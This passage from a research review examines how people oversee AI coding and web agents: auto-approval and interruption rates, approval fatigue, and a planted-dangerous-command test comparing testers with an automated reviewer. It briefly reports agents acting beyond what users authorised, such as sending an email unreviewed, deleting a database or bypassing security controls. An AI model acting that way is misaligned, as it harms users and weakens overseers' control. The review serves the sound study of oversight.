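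| Interruptions, more experienced users | about 9% of turns | Anthropic, February |
| Permission checks bypassed from the start | 25% of interactive sessions | Anthropic, August |
| Had ever bypassed checks, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users | Anthropic, August |
| Had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users | Anthropic, August |

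Experienced users auto-approve the agent's actions more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic suggests that they now oversee the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two trends are separate averages, so the users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

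Not every interruption is a check on the agent's behaviour. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were made to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An AI model classified the reasons, so these percentages are approximate.

Interruptions look rarer when counted by turn than by session. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns. If every turn had the same independent chance of an interruption, a rate of 5% per turn would mean at least one interruption in about 19% of sessions, and a rate of 9% would mean at least one in about 31%. The real shares may be lower, since interruptions probably cluster in sessions that are going badly.

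Most turns are also short. The median in the February study was about 45 seconds, so a user who auto-approves is often back in the conversation within a minute. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and a user is much less likely to watch all of a turn that long.

The June figure of 62% includes anyone who had bypassed checks or chosen "don't ask again" even once, so it does not mean that most users work unsupervised. The 25% of sessions that began with checks already off is a better guide to habit. It does not show a fall from the 40% in the February study, because that figure covers only experienced users.

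Many users who kept approval prompts had made broad exceptions to them. In June, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any shell command without approval, and another 43% had one that let it run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent. Users who still see other prompts may think they have kept more control than they have. Anthropic had an interest in showing that users avoid prompts, because it published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that checks the agent's actions.

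Programmers who stop approving actions still make many of the important decisions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and separated planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. An AI classifier attributed about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions to users. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. Many of Wheeler's participants described a similar division of labour, in which the agent does most of the work and the person gives direction.

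### Evidence from other sources

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on Anthropic's figures. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who work on public projects and agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and the rate was stable over the months of the study. The stable rate does not contradict Anthropic's finding that interruptions rise with experience, because the study tracked interruptions by date, not by how long each person had used the agent.

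Users objected far more often after a turn had finished than during it. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. This was true even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. In those sessions, users had largely stopped writing code but still judged the results. Such sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Objecting afterwards may be soon enough when an agent writes code, but it is often too late when an agent sends emails.

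The two datasets differ on how often the agent hands control back to the user. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. If their figure is typical, the agent gives users little help in deciding when to step in.

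Anthropic's February study also covers agents that other companies have built on its models. In a sample of nearly a million actions, about 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit, because the AI used to classify the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise complex tasks less, even though there is more to check.

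*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to study Codex, the company's agent for programming and other computer work. The records measure how much work people hand over, not how closely they watch it. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. People who run several agents have less attention for each, whatever their settings.

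### Why the surveys and the records differ

One explanation is that the records cover an unusual group of users. Fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled were software work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which reviews earlier evidence, also concludes that people use action-taking agents mainly for computer-based work, and notes that most of the data come from US platforms.

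Shao and colleagues compared workers' desire for automation with use of Anthropic's chatbot in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Usage records from that period therefore largely missed the workers who most wanted to hand tasks over, so they are not good evidence that programmers are keen to delegate and everyone else is reluctant.

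Programmers also set firm limits when asked directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 people who work in software, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said they would never give it access to email or other personal information. Wheeler's participants, by contrast, named communication as one of the areas they most wanted to automate. The comparison is loose because coding agents rarely need access to email, but it gives no reason to think that programmers are naturally careless.

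Programmers' answers fit the records quite well when the question is specific. Only 22.4% of Salerno's respondents said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time, which is consistent with records showing that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed checks or chosen "don't ask again" at least once. The respondents' answers about attention are harder to believe. Almost half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, but in an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

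Another explanation is that mistakes in code are easier to undo than mistaken payments. Programmers can restore earlier versions, run tests and confine an agent to an isolated environment. In Salerno's survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

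People also have to notice mistakes before they can undo them. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scan on the code that users kept and found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that users often did not see flaws they could have corrected.

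Reversibility also doesn't explain some survey answers. Wheeler's participants wanted the most automation in travel, including booking trips, even though a wrong booking can be expensive to cancel. They might have been more careful with real money at stake. Because the survey asked about hypothetical tasks, we can't tell from it whether shoppers would let agents act without approval as readily as programmers do.

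Experienced users are also a self-selected group. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the product and everyone else stays, the auto-approve rate rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic's comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study about five months later, in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

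However, 33.6% of respondents in Salerno's survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The rise in auto-approve therefore probably comes from both cautious users leaving and remaining users relaxing their checks. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session.

People may also want an agent to ask permission, but lose patience once they have to answer its requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could set standing rules for an agent. According to Salerno and colleagues, they chose "ask" for most rules. Choosing "ask" takes no extra effort when setting the rules, but each later prompt interrupts the user's work. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the point of working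 faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This fits the finding by Dykstra and colleagues that people give up control more readily when keeping it requires a new choice. The burden of repeated prompts is probably the most important reason for the real part of the gap, since a person can sincerely want control and later find it too tiresome to exercise.

Users can choose only among the settings a company offers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action covered by its permission rules, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, the researchers could not set any rules for the remote browser, so users could not approve or refuse what the agent did there. The same person could therefore appear cautious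 in chat mode and trusting in agent mode without having chosen how approval worked in either.

Defaults also affect how to read the Claude Code figures. Because approval prompts were the default, someone must have deliberately chosen to start a session without them. A session with prompts is weaker evidence that the user wanted control, since some new users may not yet have found the setting that removes them. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approve may come from users setting up the product to match preferences they already had. Now that Anthropic has made automated review the default on most plans, a session without prompts no longer shows that the user chose to give them up.

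## What makes people take control back?

A user can take control back from an agent in several ways, and studies that seem to disagree often measure different ones. Suppose an agent is booking a hotel room. The user can stop it and leave the room unbooked. They can correct it, for example by telling it to look only at rooms under £100, and let it carry on. They can take over the task and fill in the booking form themselves. Or they can let the agent finish and then stop delegating, booking every later trip without it.

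Users can stop an agent, correct it or take over from it only while it is still working. They can decide not to delegate to it again even after it has finished, as a traveller might on arriving to find the wrong booking, though this won't fix the current trip.

### Stepping in during a task

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded corrections and takeovers as they happened. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent in a web browser, which produced 400 task records. Ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it. Users could let it proceed, pause it or act themselves at any point.

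Users mostly let the AI proceed. On average, they took 1.6 of the 8.7 actions in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 actions in a task of their own. These averages imply about 500 user actions, but the paper also gives a total of 1,476, so the exact amount of intervention is uncertain.

Participants described three reasons for stepping in. The first was error, such as when the agent clicked the wrong item or kept repeating a useless step. The second was an unmet preference. Sometimes the agent ignored a limit the user had stated, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the user had never stated the preference. People who asked for toothpaste, for example, might realise they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one. The third reason was a web page the agent handled badly, such as one with a complicated menu. Some users also took over before anything had gone wrong because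 they feared a mistake they could not undo.

The toothpaste case shows why watching an agent matters even when it follows its instructions. The user discovers the preference when they see the agent about to violate it, so they can still step in, which they couldn't do if they had delegated the whole purchase and only found out when the parcel arrived.

### Measuring interventions

Huq and colleagues describe each user with several measures, including these two:

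Intervention frequency = number of interventions ÷ number of actions by user and agent together

Handback rate = number of interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ number of interventions

Consecutive user actions count as one intervention. Suppose the hotel booking takes 12 actions. The agent takes five, the user takes two to change the dates, the agent takes three more, and the user takes the last two to enter the payment details. There are two interventions in 12 actions, so the intervention frequency is 2/12, or about 17%. The agent acts again after the first intervention but not the second, so the handback rate is 50%.

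Suppose another user takes over after the agent's fifth action and completes the remaining seven alone. The intervention frequency falls to 1/12, or about 8%, although this user does more of the work. The handback rate captures the difference, falling to zero because the user never returns control to the agent. Neither measure shows whether the interventions were necessary. A low handback rate can reflect sensible caution if the user takes over only to make the final payment.

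The formulas also count only periods in which the user acts. A user who pauses the agent, reads the page and lets it continue has supervised it, but this doesn't count as an intervention. The measures therefore describe takeovers, including brief ones, better than stopping the agent.

Huq and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles based on these two measures, plus how much users did and how late they stepped in.

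| Style | Interventions | What happens afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-off | Rare | The agent completes most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selective and relatively early | The user consistently hands control back |
| Hands-on | Frequent and relatively late | User and agent alternate |
| Takeover | Infrequent and late | The user tends to finish the task |

The researchers set their clustering software to look for four groups among 20 people, an average of five per group. The result is reasonable evidence that people differ, but weak evidence that there are four kinds of user. All participants were aged 20 to 30 and already familiar with agents. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which record to submit, so the records may leave out some of the worst failures.

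### Can an agent predict when its user will step in?

If interventions follow a pattern, an agent could ask for help when its user would want to give it. Huq and colleagues trained language models on the records to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The more accurate trained model was right at 85.3% of steps. A model that always predicted "no intervention" would have scored exactly the same, because users let the agent continue at about 85% of steps. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points, but that gain is measured against untrained versions that were right only 18–24% of the time.

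The trained model was still more useful than one that always predicts no intervention, because it caught some interventions. It caught about 22% of them, or roughly eight of the 37 in the test data, and half of its predictions of an intervention were correct.

The researchers then built an agent that asked users to step in only when a model of this kind predicted that they would want to. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than the original agent across six questions on matters such as effort, control, speed and fit with their preferences. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, for example, users of the original agent gave an average of 4.05 out of 7, and users of the new one gave 5.25.

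The comparison was not randomised, and it is largely between different people at different times, because only four of the original 20 participants returned and 12 new ones joined. The four who returned may also have liked the agent more than those who did not return.

The ratings also do not measure oversight. A model trained on past interventions learns when people did step in, which may not be when they should have. Users may like being asked less often and still miss a mistake that the model predicted they would not notice.

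### Errors that people notice

Randomised experiments, including those by Dietvorst and colleagues, show that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make errors. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, cite a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017) in which one visible error significantly reduced people's reliance on an algorithm's advice, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. Both results concern people's later choices about relying on an algorithm, not whether they interrupt one while it is running.

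*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much each result changes a person's opinion of an AI. For each of 30 questions, 240 people chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer, making 7,200 choices in total. The questions came in three blocks of ten, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

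The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. If the next answer is wrong, the rule lowers the estimate by a tenth, to 72%. On average, participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the rule required, which in this example would mean lowering the estimate to about 76%.

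Such slow revision may still be compatible with algorithm aversion after a few mistakes. The estimate pools the AI's right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether errors affect confidence more than successes do. A small loss of confidence can also change a decision. If someone thinks the AI is right 75% of the time and they are right 73% of the time, a three-point drop in their confidence in the AI makes them prefer their own answer.

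Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one block began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in one block did not predict its accuracy in another. A user whose agent ruins a spreadsheet may therefore trust it less to book hotels. The reverse is more worrying for oversight, because an agent that writes well may gain unearned trust to handle money.

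Participants also delegated less when they were more confident in themselves. Their odds of delegating were about 14% lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher, holding belief in the AI constant, and about 21% higher when their belief in the AI was 10 points higher. But the researchers measured confidence and did not vary it, so something else about confident people could explain part of the difference.

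A chess study adds players' own accounts of what changed their minds. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 21 players shared each move with an AI. One partner chose the type of piece, such as a knight, and the other chose where to move it. Players picked their role on every turn and switched on 405 of 1,167 moves. A switch was closer to a correction in how the work was divided. It was not a takeover, since players always kept one half of the decision and delegated the other.

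In interviews, players linked these choices to the AI's blunders and the risk they perceived. One player lost a knight early and then tended to choose the piece type, to limit the moves that "the AI could screw up". Others let the AI choose the piece when they faced too many options or had little time.

However, the measured difficulty of the position did not predict switching. Players may have responded to risks that the measure missed, or misjudged which positions were dangerous. Their moves were also worse after a switch, with an expected loss about 29% greater than when they kept the same role. Switching may not have caused the worse moves, because players may have switched when they were already confused. Still, the result shows that people don't necessarily improve the division of work when they change it.

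All of this depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of 23 kinds of agent failure. The kinds that participants considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). For instance, they rated an agent bypassing security controls as both very serious and hard to notice. Some participants were imagining failures they had never experienced, so the ratings may be wrong. But if they are roughly right, people are generally less likely to step in when a failure is more serious.

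### Delegation regret

People can also want control back when an agent has made no error. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with the agent OpenClaw. After each task, students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
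| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but students felt the least need to approve it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people most want to approve actions that they cannot undo and that other people will see, such as sending an email to a professor.

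They call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction with an action the user did not authorise, even when the result is good. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without checking with them. One said the agent had done "a good job with the information provided" but still thought sending it without review was risky.

The word "unauthorised" needs care, because the task was to have the agent draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected it to pause for review. People who ask an agent to "write and send" something may think they have authorised only the writing and will still decide whether to send it, so an agent that follows the request literally can do something they regret.

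The study had too few participants to establish how common this is, and all of them were computer science undergraduates at one university. The difference between the email and the other tasks was large and unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. In the assignment check, the agent only named a file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. The difference may therefore depend on whether the agent acted or only advised, regardless of whether the action was reversible. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the students' displeasure may have been about its quality. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the version of OpenClaw they used did not show emails before sending them.

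Besides caring whether an action could be undone, some students seem to have minded not being told about it. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, though they could have deleted it in seconds.

The ratings record what students wished had happened, not whether they tried to stop the agent. Afterwards, none said they would refuse to use it, though nine said they would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. A bad experience may lead people to delegate less without stopping altogether.

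Complaints on Reddit follow a similar pattern. Mittal and colleagues found 276 reports there of agents taking consequential steps without asking, compared with 81 of agents asking when they didn't need to. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than an unnecessary question, so these numbers don't show which problem is more common.

### Giving up a profitable delegate

In a pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, people abandoned an algorithm that earned them more on average. Each pair of participants played rival firms selling the same product to 60 simulated buyers who would pay at most 4. Buyers chose the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If one charged 3 instead, it earned 180 that round and its rival earned nothing.

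The algorithm started at a price of 4. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. This made undercutting unprofitable in the long run. Participants practised against the algorithm before the paid games began.

Of the 300 participants, 100 had no algorithm, 100 could let the algorithm do all their pricing for a whole game, and 100 could receive its recommendations and override them. At the start of each of five games, everyone with access chose again whether to use the algorithm. Participants who refused it after handing over pricing in an earlier game had stopped delegating, while overriding a recommendation was a form of correction.

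Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across groups and games. It averaged about 53% when participants had to hand over all pricing and about 82% when the algorithm only recommended. This fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people are more willing to use a model they can adjust. Adoption also fell over the five games, by about 5 percentage points per game when participants had to hand over control and by about 2 when they did not have to.

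| Average profit per round | Rival hands over pricing | Rival sets prices by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant hands over pricing | 120 | 57 |
| Participant sets prices by hand | 95 | 50 |

On these averages, participants earned more by handing over pricing, whatever the rival did. But they saw only their own results, which were often worse. In the first game, 59% of those who delegated against a human rival earned less than the average for two humans playing each other. Some rivals repeatedly undercut the algorithm, although doing so also cost them money. Participants whose algorithm was repeatedly undercut earned about 21 per round, compared with 90 for those whose rivals did not do this. They could not intervene during a game, so their only remedy was to keep control in the next one.

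A person in this position may stop delegating because they see a rival earning more, even if they don't think the algorithm made a mistake. Normann and colleagues think some participants undercut the algorithm because they wanted to outperform the other player, even if it meant earning less themselves.

Participants who could override the algorithm often did so. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed it 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game. When both players used the algorithm, they earned about 69 per round if they could override it and 120 if they could not. As in the trading games of Zhu and colleagues, people lowered their earnings by overriding good proposals.

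Buyers, however, would have benefited from people taking control back. The algorithm earned more by keeping prices high, and by the last game prices were lower in both groups with an algorithm than in the group without one. Whether people were wrong to take control back depends on whether buyers' interests count as well as sellers'.

### Experience

Evidence on whether experience makes people take back control is mixed. The fall in adoption over five games suggests that it might. In Anthropic's records, experienced users interrupted their agent more often but also auto-approved more of its actions. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants who had lived through a failure said they were more willing to delegate again than those who had only imagined it, by almost a full point on a five-point scale.

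Familiarity may make failures less frightening because users learn how to deal with them. One participant discarded an agent's unwanted changes and redid the work personally, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. The longer-term remedy participants proposed most often was changing the agent's instructions (36% of such remedies). Others included limiting its permissions and checking its work by hand.

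But the survey recruited only people who were using agents. It would have missed anyone who gave up on them after a failure, so its respondents would seem more forgiving than the average person who has tried an agent.

People can also come to rely less on an AI that gives good advice. In an online experiment on personal finance decisions, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that expert users relied less on an AI's advice the more they used it, even though the advice was always appropriate. The paper attributes this to the effort of evaluating the advice, which builds up over time. If so, the same effort could lead experts to return to their own judgment and others to accept whatever the AI proposes.

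### How strong is the evidence for each predictor?

The table ranks six predictors by how well the evidence supports them, not by how much they affect behaviour.

| Predictor | Best evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Visible error | Randomised experiments | Reliance on later forecasts or advice | Little of it tests stopping an agent mid-task |
| 2. Self-confidence | 7,200 choices recorded by Biswas and colleagues | Answering personally instead of delegating | Confidence measured, not varied |
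| 3. Unmet preferences | Users' reasons in the study by Huq and colleagues | Corrections and takeovers | 20 young users and no comparison group |
| 4. Irreversibility | Ratings collected by Pochampally and colleagues | Wish for approval | No behaviour measured; tasks differ in other ways |
| 5. Experience | Repeated games, usage records and surveys | Ceasing to delegate, interruptions and intentions | Results conflict |
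| 6. Personal style | Four groups found by Huq and colleagues | Frequency and timing of takeovers | About five people per group |

Self-confidence ranks above unmet preferences because the evidence for it comes from a much larger experiment, with a clear alternative on every question. In everyday use, people probably correct an agent more often because of unmet preferences, since instructions are often incomplete. Irreversibility may also matter more than its rank suggests. Researchers could test this by letting people stop the same agent just before it sends an email, with only half of them able to recall the email afterwards.

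There is some evidence for personal style beyond the four groups. Biswas and colleagues found that people who generally trusted automation initially rated the AI as more accurate and delegated more to it. But trusting automation in general is different from having a stable habit of taking over late or handing control back.

### Revoking a standing delegation

Many agents will have standing permission to act until told otherwise, for example to pay bills or reorder groceries. Very little evidence exists on when people withdraw such permission. The students used OpenClaw for less than an hour, the chess players completed one full game, and the participants in the pricing experiment made all five adoption choices in a single session. None of these studies followed a person from granting a standing permission to revoking it.

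Research on why people abandon technology is relevant, but it measures something broader than taking back control. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English (AI-IDLE)* (2026), a study of university students, defines discontinuance as stopping, suspending, reducing or abandoning a technology after adopting it, or intending to do so. It separates people who stopped from people who never started, because only those who stopped can compare their experience with what they expected. The distinction also matters for AI agents, since a survey of people who don't delegate would mix those who were never interested with those who tried it and were let down.

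People can also stop using an agent without revoking its authority. A user who loses interest in a shopping agent may never open it again but leave it with access to their bank card. In a company's records, this person would appear to have stopped delegating, even though the agent could still spend their money. To study revocation properly, researchers would need to know when users granted and withdrew each permission, and what the agent did in between.

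## Does approving each action keep a person in control?

Users who watch an agent have to notice a problem before they can step in. An approval prompt should remove that need, because the software shows the user each action and waits for an answer before carrying it out. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and an approval prompt reliably meets only one of them, causal power. The user can stop the action in time, which Summer Yue could not do from her phone. But a prompt can't make the user understand the command or pay attention to it.

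### What the user sees

Commands are hard to understand because approval prompts usually show their text and not their effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine instruction to remove the files left over from building a program and build it again. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. Although the prompt looks the same, the command removes only the leftover files in one project, and removes the source code and the project's history in another.

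*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved an action based on an uninformative prompt. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to do this.

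Many developers say they approve requests without reading them closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they skim permission requests and 20.6% said they approve them by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review.

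Developers who carefully checked the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone can read every line an agent writes and still miss a command that deletes data, because the deletion does not appear in the code.

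### How approval becomes a habit

A user who carefully reads every approval prompt spends almost all of that time on safe commands. If one command in 500 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes five seconds, the user spends about 42 minutes reading for each dangerous command they meet. A user who stops reading saves that time and comes to no harm until a dangerous command arrives.

Repetition also dulls people's attention, even when they haven't decided to save time. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found in brain scans that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further after that. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found that behaviour changed in a similar way, with users becoming much less likely to heed permission warnings over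 three weeks. The decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

Prompts often interrupt people who are busy with something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One said they had opened the chart "with a very specific goal" and the alert was not a priority at that moment. An approval prompt can similarly interrupt a programmer who has moved on to other work while an agent runs.

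Medical alerts are an older, well-measured case. Clinical software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them to offer vaccines or tests, but they can ignore these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.6 million alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

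Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for why clinicians don't accept alerts. If clinicians were overloaded, they would accept fewer alerts when they received many at once or saw the same ones again. If they became used to an alert, they would accept it often when it was new and less often over the following months.

The evidence supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. If they accepted 20% at three per visit, for example, they would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and seeing more patients had no measurable effect on acceptance.

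These comparisons between clinicians suggest that removing repeated and unnecessary prompts would help more than giving people time to recover, though they do not prove that extra reminders caused the drop. Approval prompts may be even easier to ignore than medical alerts, because medical software shows an alert only when it has found a possible reason for one, while an agent that requests approval for every action does so even for harmless ones.

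### One dangerous command

It's hard to tell how many dangerous commands people approve in ordinary use, because nobody has a complete list of them. Anthropic avoided this problem in a study it published in August 2026 by planting a dangerous command in each session. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

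Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the other numbers below are calculated from these counts by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
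| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. Human approval adds almost nothing when people pay this little attention and the reviewer works this well.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest from the start.

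Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. More breaks or fewer prompts would not solve either problem.

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Its 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping in which seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They were also selective about which ones they allowed, as 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

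Several differences could explain why these participants caught more than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unwanted actions were also common, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. The two percentages also measure different skills, blocking an unwanted purchase and recognising a destructive command.

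In another version of the experiment, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than when they had to answer all 18 prompts, so cutting the number of prompts brought no visible improvement. A reviewer can therefore flag every unwanted action and still have little effect if users approve what it flags. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since a user may welcome a call to the airport that they didn't request.

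### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and suggests that many users click reflexively, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 20 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, someone who refuses exactly those 20 approves 99.8%. A user who approves 97% refuses 300 commands, at least 280 of which are safe. The same 97% could come from someone who reads every prompt and often refuses commands that are harmless but unhelpful, or from someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random and so stops, on average, fewer than one of the 20 dangerous commands.

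Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. But the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Researchers can tell careful users from careless ones only if they know which actions deserved refusal, as they did in the planted-command experiment.

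Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a far higher share than for individual actions. Vigilance may explain part of the difference, since a plan is easier to read than a command and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. But a user can also reject a safe plan because reading it made them realise they wanted something else, like the people who remembered their favourite toothpaste only when the agent chose another.

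In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. If people reject plans for similar reasons, many rejections have little to do with danger. Researchers could test how vigilant people are by planting a dangerous step in a plan.

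### How an automated reviewer works

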